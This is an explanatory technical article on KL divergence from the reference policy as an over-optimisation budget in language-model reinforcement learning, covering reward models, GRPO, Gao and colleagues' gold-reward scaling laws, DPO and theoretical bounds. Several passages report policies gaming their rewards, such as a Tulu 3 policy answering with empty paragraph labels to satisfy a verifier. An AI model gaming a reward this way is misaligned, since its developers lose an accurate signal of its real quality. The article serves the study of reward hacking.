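# KL divergence from the reference policy as an over-optimisation budget in reasoning-model training

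## Background: the reference policy, KL divergence and the idea of a budget

Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage in training a language model. By then the model can already continue text and, in most cases, imitate good answers. Developers give it a prompt, sample a response, score it with a number called the reward, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Over many thousands of prompts, this can make the model much better at mathematics or at following instructions. It also moves the model away from the one the developers started with. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved.

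Some researchers treat that distance as a budget. On this view, training helps until the model has moved a certain distance from the reference policy, and does harm after that. The idea comes from work on models trained on human preferences. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, are trained largely against automatic checkers, and it is much less clear that the same budget exists for them.

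A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a given prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could write. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a *policy*, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the term to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They started with a policy identical to GPT-2 and trained it while keeping a copy of the original fixed. This fixed copy is the reference policy. Most work uses the model at the start of reinforcement learning as the reference, though Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a checkpoint from earlier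 reinforcement learning can also serve.

### Where the reward comes from

Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, so developers use people's judgements to train a model that scores summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labelers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward model, a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, to about 64,000 such comparisons. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ is the score of the preferred summary, r₀ is the score of the other, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. If one summary scores 2 points higher than the other, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers it is 88 per cent.

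Reward models fit human preferences imperfectly, in ways that training can exploit. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger of the two main reward models scored the improved version higher 62.6 per cent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time. A policy trained to maximise this model's score therefore has some incentive to be wordy.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In RLVR, the reward comes from a verifier, an ordinary program that returns a fixed amount (10 in this recipe) if the response passes and 0 if it fails. For the school word problems in the GSM8K dataset, the program extracts the final number in the response and compares it with the known answer. If a prompt asks for five paragraphs, a small function counts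 them. For code, the verifier can run unit tests.

Both kinds of score only approximate the quality developers want. That quality is called the true reward, and the score that training maximises is called the proxy reward. Measuring the true reward requires careful human judgement of every response, so experimenters sometimes replace it with a gold reward, which they can compute at any time. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. They could then compare the proxy and gold rewards throughout training without more human labelling.

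Many reasoning recipes use rewards to update the policy through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy produces a group of responses to each prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If one response in a group of four is right and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, the right response gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four are right, or all wrong, the prompt contributes nothing. GRPO uses the group average to estimate the expected reward. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second network for this, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO does not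 require a verifier, and *DeepSeekMath* used it with a learned reward model.

### How KL divergence measures distance

For a prompt x, write π(y|x) for the probability of response y under the policy and π_ref(y|x) for its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence, as *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) defines it, is a sum over all possible responses:

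KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

KL divergence is calculated by dividing the trained policy's probability of each response by the reference policy's, taking the logarithm of that ratio, and averaging the results with the trained policy's probabilities as weights. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The reference policy must give every response some probability, because the divergence is infinite if the trained policy can produce a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

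Take a prompt with only three possible responses, and let training shift probability towards response C.

| Stage | Response A | Response B | Response C | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Early in training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Later in training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Only C remains | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.39 |

For the later policy, response A contributes 0.10 × log(0.10/0.50), or −0.16. Response B contributes −0.09, and response C contributes 0.80 × log(0.80/0.25), or 0.93. The total is 0.68 nats. Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives 0.74 nats. This asymmetry is one reason why, as Lambert points out, "KL distance" is a loose term for something that is not a true distance.

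The calculation does not depend on whether C is a good response. The KL divergence is 0.68 nats whether C is the correct answer or a hack, meaning a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task.

A real model has far too many possible responses to sum over, so practitioners sample responses from the policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the difference. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, a KL figure in nats means little unless the length of the responses is also known. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed at 8 nats for continuations of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token. Over a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, the same 8 nats would be less than a thousandth of a nat per token.

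### What over-optimisation looks like

Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimised one summarising policy against an early version of their reward model, reaching a KL of 250. One Reddit post was by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, and a person summarised it in roughly those words. The policy's summary began: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of different posts, about a landlord who would not repair a fridge and a roommate who kept another tenant's rent, repeated much of the same wording, including the misspellings and the closing "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist, but the policy had learned a style that the reward model scored highly and people disliked.

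Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute it to a change in the data. A reward model learns from responses that earlier policies generated. As training continues, the current policy's responses resemble those less and less, so the reward model's scores for them become unreliable. If this account is right, it makes sense to monitor the policy's distance from the reference policy, because the reference usually resembles the models whose responses the labelers compared.

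### Penalty, budget and reading

The usual precaution puts the distance into the training objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard form, in which the policy maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and the coefficient β sets the price of each nat. In the three-response example, let C earn a reward of 1 and the others nothing. With β at 1, the early policy scores 0.33 and the later one 0.12, so the extra movement does not pay. With β at 0.1 they score 0.48 and 0.73, and a policy that produces only C does better still, at 0.86. The coefficient has meaning only relative to the size of the reward. A β of 0.05 in *Tulu 3*, where a correct answer earns 10, is as weak as a β of 0.005 where it earns 1.

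Stiennon and colleagues included the KL term to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also used it to keep text coherent and on topic, which their reward did not cover because their labelers judged only style.

Discussions of "the KL" in a training run often conflate a penalty, a budget and a measurement. The penalty, which is the term just described, slows movement away from the reference policy but doesn't determine how far the policy finally moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different distances from the reference policy.

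A budget is a limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, past which developers expect further optimisation to do harm. Ziegler and colleagues came close to this when they replaced the fixed β with a controller that adjusts β to steer the KL towards a chosen target. If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 12, the controller raises β by 2 per cent at each update, and it lowers β when the KL is below the target. But their purpose was to make runs comparable, and they did not base the target on evidence of harm. Gao and colleagues provided that evidence when they described KL as "a resource to be spent" and measured how gold reward first rises and then falls as KL increases. A budget needs only a measured KL and a rule for stopping, not a penalty, and Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in nearly all their reinforcement-learning runs.

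The KL reading is the measured distance from the reference policy, logged during training whether or not it enters the objective. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert shows a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the verifier's reward climbs while the logged KL rises and then fluctuates, which he calls a healthy shape. He adds that practitioners watch this curve because a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

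A recipe can therefore drop the KL penalty and still measure KL. Many reasoning recipes have dropped the penalty. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, writes out the penalised objective and then sets β to zero, in line with recent practice. Measuring KL still requires the frozen reference model to score the sampled responses, and common software does not do this by default. Hugging Face's open-source *GRPO Trainer* sets β to zero unless the user changes it, and logs KL only when β is not zero. A developer who accepts the default therefore has neither the penalty nor the KL measurement needed to enforce a budget.

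PPO and GRPO also limit how far the policy can move from a very recent version of itself in a single round of updates. Over many rounds, the policy can still move far from the reference.

### From preference training to reasoning training

A KL budget is useful only if distance from the reference policy indicates when the proxy reward stops tracking the true reward. Reasoning models raise a further doubt about this, because the explanation Ackermann and colleagues give does not apply in the same form to a verifier. A program that compares two numbers has no training data for the policy to move away from, and it works as well on strange text as on familiar text. Lambert concludes that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, and that the KL penalty therefore matters less.

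Verifiable rewards are less prone to over-optimisation, but not immune to it. When *Tulu 3* trained on prompts with checkable constraints and set β to only 0.01, the policy over-optimised against the verifier and stopped producing meaningful content. In most of its comparisons, runs that moved further from the starting model also had lower average scores across a broad set of benchmarks, although in one set of runs the largest KL went with the highest average. A policy can also comply with a constraint without giving any meaningful content when the penalty is stronger. In a sample from a run with β at 0.1, which *Tulu 3* presents as not over-optimised, the prompt asked for the length of a pen in five paragraphs, and the response consisted of the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5" and some dividers.

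Training reward alone would not have exposed any of this. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a training run on Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs that code meets its specification. Late in training, the verifier's reward kept improving on the training prompts while the results on held-out prompts diverged from it. The same verifier scored both sets, so the divergence is evidence of over-fitting to the training prompts more than of reward hacking. Even so, the rising reward did not establish that the model had become better at the task.

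Even if a budget exists for reasoning models, its size may not carry over from one run to the next. *Tulu 3* trained two versions of a model on GSM8K, one of them weaker at the start. Both reached the same verifier reward with the same β, but the weaker one ended with a larger KL from its reference policy. A large KL can therefore mean that the model had much to learn. The three-response example shows that a hack can also take over at a small KL. If the reference policy already produces the hack one time in four, making it certain takes 1.39 nats, whereas making a correct solution certain takes 6.9 nats if the reference finds it one time in a thousand.

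## Preference-training experiments with a known gold reward

The idea of a KL budget goes back to experiments that Gao and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2022. They were studying Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, and wanted to know how quickly this happens to a reward model. This required a scale for the amount of optimisation. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an OpenAI post from earlier that year, had already proposed KL divergence. In the post's simple example, responses are drawn from the reference policy until one falls inside a chosen subset, and that one is kept. The KL divergence of this procedure from the reference policy is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability, so a KL of 10 nats corresponds to accepting about one response in 22,000.

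### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues copied the training set-up of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. The prompts were instructions for a wide range of language tasks, and the policies were GPT-3 models that had already learned to imitate human demonstrations. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 100,000 synthetic comparisons. Each comparison paired two responses to the same prompt, and the one with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred. They held back a tenth of the comparisons for testing and trained the proxy reward models on the rest. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance. They then shifted the gold scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and rescaled them to a variance of 1.

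The experiments used two methods to raise the proxy reward, PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It does not train the policy, but the selection makes responses with high proxy reward more likely, so it defines a new policy with some KL divergence from the initial one.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling

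For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the distance with a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the initial policy can be derived by giving each response a rank u between 0 (the lowest proxy reward) and 1 (the highest), assuming no ties. Under the initial policy, every value of u is equally likely. Under best-of-n, the density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n samples may be the best one and the other n − 1 must all fall below it. That density is also the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, so the KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1)·log u over the selected responses. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

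The KL is 5.91 nats (6.91 − 1.00) with n = 1,000 and 10.00 nats (11.00 − 1.00) with n = 60,000, so sixty times as much sampling adds only about 4 nats.

The formula is exact only if responses never repeat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is in general an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives it as a bound. The true KL can be far below this bound when a few responses hold most of the probability. Suppose the response with the highest proxy reward already has a probability of one in four. Best-of-1,000 picks it practically every time, so the true KL is about log 4, or 1.39 nats, while the formula gives 5.91. The formula should be close for long free-form answers, which seldom repeat word for word.

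### Two laws for the gold reward

In both kinds of optimisation, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fit the gold reward well if the horizontal axis is d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward R, measured as a gain over the initial policy, follows

R(d) = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

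The constants α and β were fitted separately for each method. Here β describes how strongly further movement away from the reference policy reduces the gain. It is different from the penalty coefficient in the training objective, which was zero in these runs.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). The gain falls back to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β·log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the d at the peak and e² (about 7.4) times the KL.

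With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the reinforcement-learning law peaks at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, which is a KL of 20.1 nats.

| KL from the initial policy (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.14 | −0.84 |

A KL budget doesn't have to be precise to be useful, because the curve is quite flat near its peak. For any α and β, a policy that stops at half the best KL keeps 95 per cent of the peak gain, and one that stops at double it keeps 92 per cent.

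The budget still has to be in the right region, and small changes in the constants move that region a long way. The peak falls to 7.4 nats if β is 0.5 instead of 0.4, and rises to 106 nats if β is 0.3. Gao and colleagues found that α hardly depended on the size of the proxy reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A developer who measures the right budget with one reward model therefore can't assume that it holds for another.

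The reinforcement-learning law also fails very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this fault, but they either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the reward model's errors on responses unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They interpret the β term as mostly a measure of this failure. Their reason is that random noise in the proxy reward would slow the gains in gold reward but not reverse them. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then selecting for a high proxy reward brings, on average, half a point of gold reward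 for each extra point of proxy reward.

### Why KL works as a budget within one method

Gao and colleagues chose the form of their best-of-n law after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-60,000, and the law still held up to 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they also tested how well fits made at low KL extended to higher KL, but they had already seen the higher-KL data when they chose the form.

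Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. This is surprising because a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. A second comparison, against a 3-billion-parameter proxy, gave similar results. If this held generally, a developer could measure the budget on a small policy and apply it to a large one, but two policy sizes are thin evidence that it does.

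Gao and colleagues also ran experiments with a KL penalty, varying its coefficient. The coefficient did not change the gold reward at a given KL. A larger penalty made the KL level off sooner, and the gold reward levelled off with it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on other training settings. Taken at face value, it favours measuring KL over penalising it, because a developer can get the same gold reward by stopping at the right KL as by tuning a penalty to end up there.

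### Where KL stops being comparable

A KL budget measured for one optimisation method doesn't apply to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and over-optimisation began at a higher KL. Best-of-n only picks among responses that the initial policy already produces, and its KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step updates the policy produced by the previous one, and without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

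When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than against KL, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, because some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially and add very little KL. This reasoning also applies within a single method.

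The curves are also averages over many prompts, and a single prompt need not follow them. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With the 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a remark about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. By n = 30,000 the selected response was a definition of a pothole, and the gold score had recovered to 0.55, higher than for "A sponge" even though the definition is a worse answer.

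As that last score illustrates, the gold reward is itself a reward model. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not any difference between the gold model and what people want. None of the policies could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may not hold for policies that can.

They also worked out what should happen if developers replace the reward model along the way. Suppose k reward models take turns, each trained on fresh responses and each covering an equal share of the distance d. If α and β stay constant and the stretches of d simply add up, the law becomes

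R(d) = d(α − β·log d + β·log k)

The peak then moves to k times the original d, or k² times the original KL. In the worked example, one replacement (k = 2) would move the peak from 20 to 80 nats and double the gain there. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail once the stretches became too short. But it does suggest that each reward model has its own KL budget.

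### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy without a separate reward model. They use pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and raise the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against the reference policy. A larger coefficient in the loss keeps the policy closer to the reference, as a larger KL penalty would.

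Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO have no proxy reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that they would show over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of the KL coefficient for each method. In place of a gold reward, they used a win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

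The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased under all three algorithms. Many runs with a loose KL constraint did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. IPO kept KL lower than the other two at the same coefficient and was less prone to over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL, fitted about equally well. The data support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't determine the curve's exact shape, and the formula for the peak depends on that shape.

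Policy size mattered here, unlike in the earlier experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference at the same coefficients and began to over-optimise almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues varied the policy while keeping the reward model fixed. In direct alignment, the policy serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy also means a better reward model.

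Rafailov and colleagues also found a drawback to small budgets. They measured how well a response's length alone explained the change in its log-probability relative to the reference policy. Length explained more of the change in smaller models and under tighter KL constraints. They hypothesise that a model limited by its size or its KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates good responses from bad ones, and in human preference data length is such a feature. If so, a tight budget can encourage a crude form of the over-optimisation it is meant to prevent. A version of DPO that corrects for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

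The usual training statistics could not be used to detect the problem. Within a given model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the policy ranked preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference data that constrains the policy too little. Suppose the data contains only two judgements about a prompt, one preferring response A to B and the other preferring B to A. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that puts all its probability on a response C that appears in no comparison.

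### How the budget grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons tolerate more optimisation, as expected, but they could not find a simple description of the relationship. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance. Beyond that, more data helped. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, whereas training for four passes over the same comparisons made none.

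Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a rule for how large the budget should be. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. A policy with a KL budget of K, trained on M comparisons, can then gain at most roughly

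σ·√(2·min{K, log(pM)})

The square-root growth is a theoretical result. For example, if σ is 1 and pM is 3,000, whose natural logarithm is about 8, a budget of 2 nats allows a gain of up to 2, and a budget of 8 nats allows up to 4. A budget of 32 nats still allows only 4, because the comparisons hold no more information about which responses are good. KL beyond 8 nats can't raise that limit and may do harm. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in line with log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats.

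To test the scaling, they used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated all the responses. The datasets ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on a thousand, with 300 comparisons per prompt. For each trained proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n for many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They repeated this with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to approximate the policy that KL-penalised training would ideally reach.

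The peak gold reward grew with the square root of log M, where M is the amount of preference data. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, that curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation across ten reward models, compared with 80.3 per cent for a curve in √M and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. When noise flipped a third of the labels, the square root of log M still explained about 95 per cent or slightly more. These results are convincing evidence that returns to preference data diminish very quickly. They are weaker evidence for the square root in particular, since log M without the root explained 99.0 per cent with noiseless labels and fit slightly better with noisy labels for the smallest proxy.

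The budget rule remains mostly a prediction. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak but not the KL at which it occurs. Their sweep ended at n = 8,192, or 8 nats, while log M for the largest dataset is 12.6, so if p is near 1 the predicted budget lies outside the range they searched. They also selected among existing responses without training any policy. Because PPO uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, a budget in nats from this kind of experiment would probably be far too small for reinforcement learning. The budget's slow growth with M may still carry over. The rule gives no budget for RLVR, because a verifier has no comparisons to count.

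### How far the policy moves, and in which direction

The KL penalty discourages every kind of movement away from the reference policy equally. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared it with SignCert-PO, a method that discourages only the movements for which the reward model is unreliable.

SignCert-PO builds on Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. If the reward model gets the sign of a response's advantage wrong, training reinforces a bad response or suppresses a good one. SignCert-PO therefore calculates Δ, the amount the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign. Δ is the size of the advantage divided by the distance between the response's internal features and the group's average. The method then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where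 ε is a threshold. With ε at 0.2, a response with a Δ of 2 keeps 90 per cent of its advantage, and one with a Δ of 0.25 keeps 20 per cent. If Δ is below ε, the factor is negative and the update reverses direction.

Ono and colleagues used the gold-reward design to train Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies on summarisation and general instructions, usually with a proxy reward model of the same size as the policy. The gold reward came from an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the smaller policies and from GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. On summarisation, with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the gold reward under Dr.GRPO peaked at a KL of around 100 nats and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. As the KL grew, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards chance level, 50 per cent, whereas under SignCert-PO it stayed near 60 per cent.

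The summaries were at most 63 tokens long, so a peak near 100 nats is more than 1.5 nats per token. Any figure from these experiments would need to be adjusted for length before it could serve as a budget for a reasoning model, and the experiments don't show what that adjustment should be.

Ono and colleagues tried six KL penalty coefficients, from 0 to 0.2, for Dr.GRPO on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Larger coefficients kept the policy closer to the reference, but their own method, SignCert-PO, reached a higher peak gold reward, at a moderate KL, than Dr.GRPO did with any of these coefficients. They explain that the penalty controls how far the policy moves, while SignCert-PO controls the direction. This fits with Gao and colleagues' finding that changing the penalty only moves a policy along one curve of gold reward against KL. Changing which responses the reward reinforces can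 put the policy on a better curve.

Win rates against reference summaries, judged by the gold model, show how much of the improvement comes from the direction in which training moves the policy and how much comes from stopping before over-optimisation.

| Method (Pythia, 1 billion parameters) | Win rate after training | Best win rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.2% | 52.3% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 55.8% |
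| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 62.1% |

After training, SignCert-PO was 39 percentage points ahead of Dr.GRPO. Stopping Dr.GRPO at its best point would have closed almost 35 of those points, so a well-chosen KL limit could have prevented most of the damage in this experiment. But Ono and colleagues used the gold reward to find that point, and a developer doesn't have the gold reward.

Retraining the reward model helped almost as much. When Ono and colleagues kept Dr.GRPO but retrained the reward model every 100,000 samples, using Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama's correction, the win rate after training rose from 21.0 to 57.6 per cent. This result comes from a single run, but it agrees with the calculation that each new reward model extends the budget.

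SignCert-PO also needs tuning. Ono and colleagues set its threshold, ε, so that a chosen share of responses fell below it, and they chose that share by the win rate under the gold model on the evaluation prompts. The final win rate was 20.3 per cent when the share was 10 per cent, no better than Dr.GRPO. It was 60.0 per cent at a share of 40 per cent and 53.4 per cent at a share of 50 per cent.

The advantage was also largest where the reward model was weakest. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on summarisation, Dr.GRPO finished at 66.9 per cent and SignCert-PO at 66.0, a difference well within the variation between runs. For a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, Dr.GRPO finished at 87.3 per cent and SignCert-PO at 89.0, from one run each.

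## Theory: what a limit on KL guarantees

The fitted gold-reward curves take a simple form when plotted against the square root of KL. The square root also appears in a theorem that puts the same limit on how far a policy's average reward can rise above or fall below the reference policy's. A small KL therefore rules out both a large gain and a large loss, but KL doesn't determine whether the average reward rises or falls.

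### The square-root bound

Aouad and colleagues give a short proof of the KL half of their budget rule, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* had proved a bound with the same square root two years earlier. Let R be the reward of a response and μ its average under the reference policy. R can be the true reward, even though nobody can measure it. The proof assumes that R is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy with parameter σ, which means that for every number t

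E_ref[exp(t(R − μ))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2)

where E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality. Roughly, then, extreme rewards must be no more common than they would be in a normal distribution.

The proof starts by comparing the policy π with an artificial distribution. Take any function f of the response, multiply each response's reference probability by exp(f), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Call the result π_f. The definition of KL divergence then gives

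KL(π ‖ π_f) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[f] + log E_ref[exp(f)]

KL divergence is never negative, so

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(f)]

Now let f be t(R − μ) for some positive t. The left side becomes t times the policy's gain in average reward. If the policy is within K nats of the reference, the right side is at most K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, so we can pick the t that makes the right side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. The two terms are then equal, and their sum is the bound:

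gain ≤ σ·√(2K)

The same argument limits how far the average reward can fall, because the sub-Gaussian condition covers negative values of t and so also holds for −R. A policy within half a nat of the reference therefore has an average reward within one σ of the reference's.

No better bound follows from these assumptions. If R is normally distributed under the reference policy, shifting the whole distribution by δ gives a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²) nats. A divergence of K nats therefore allows a shift of exactly σ·√(2K), up or down.

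The proxy reward determines whether training raises or lowers the true reward. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study the policy that maximises proxy reward minus β times KL. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its proxy reward. They show that the change in true reward from the reference policy equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the true reward and that factor. True reward therefore rises if training favours responses with above-average true reward, and falls if it favours responses with below-average true reward.

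An invented example shows how the true reward can rise and then fall as β is lowered. Suppose half the reference policy's responses score 0 on both proxy and true reward, 49 per cent score 1 on both, and 1 per cent have a proxy reward of 2 but a true reward of −1. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.48. With β at 1, the optimal policy is 0.13 nats from the reference and its average true reward is 0.66. With β at 0.1, it is 4.6 nats away, almost every response comes from the bad 1 per cent, and the average true reward is close to −1.

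Monteiro Paes and colleagues also replace the square root, which is only an upper limit, with an exact formula for the gain in the reward that training maximises. At the optimum, the gain is β times the sum of the KL divergences from the policy to the reference and from the reference to the policy. When they measured real policies on a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling came close to the optimum, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. Some of the KL from reinforcement learning evidently comes from changes that don't increase the reward, as the gold-reward experiments also suggested.

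### Heavy-tailed errors

Without the sub-Gaussian assumption, a KL limit can fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and consider the case where the error has a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(tx) times that chance goes to infinity for every positive t. The average of exp(tR) is then infinite, so the proof above fails because it needs that average to be finite.

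Kwa and colleagues show that the bound fails too, by constructing policies that violate it. They choose a high threshold and raise the probability of errors above it to a constant divided by the threshold, keeping everything else in proportion. For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ under the reference policy, and the constant is 10.

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, reference policy | Chance of exceeding it, new policy | KL (nats) |
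|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

In every row, the extreme errors contribute at least 10 points to the average proxy reward. The KL falls towards zero because the policy changes its behaviour on a smaller and smaller fraction of responses. Increasing the constant would raise the proxy reward to any desired level, with the KL still arbitrarily close to zero.

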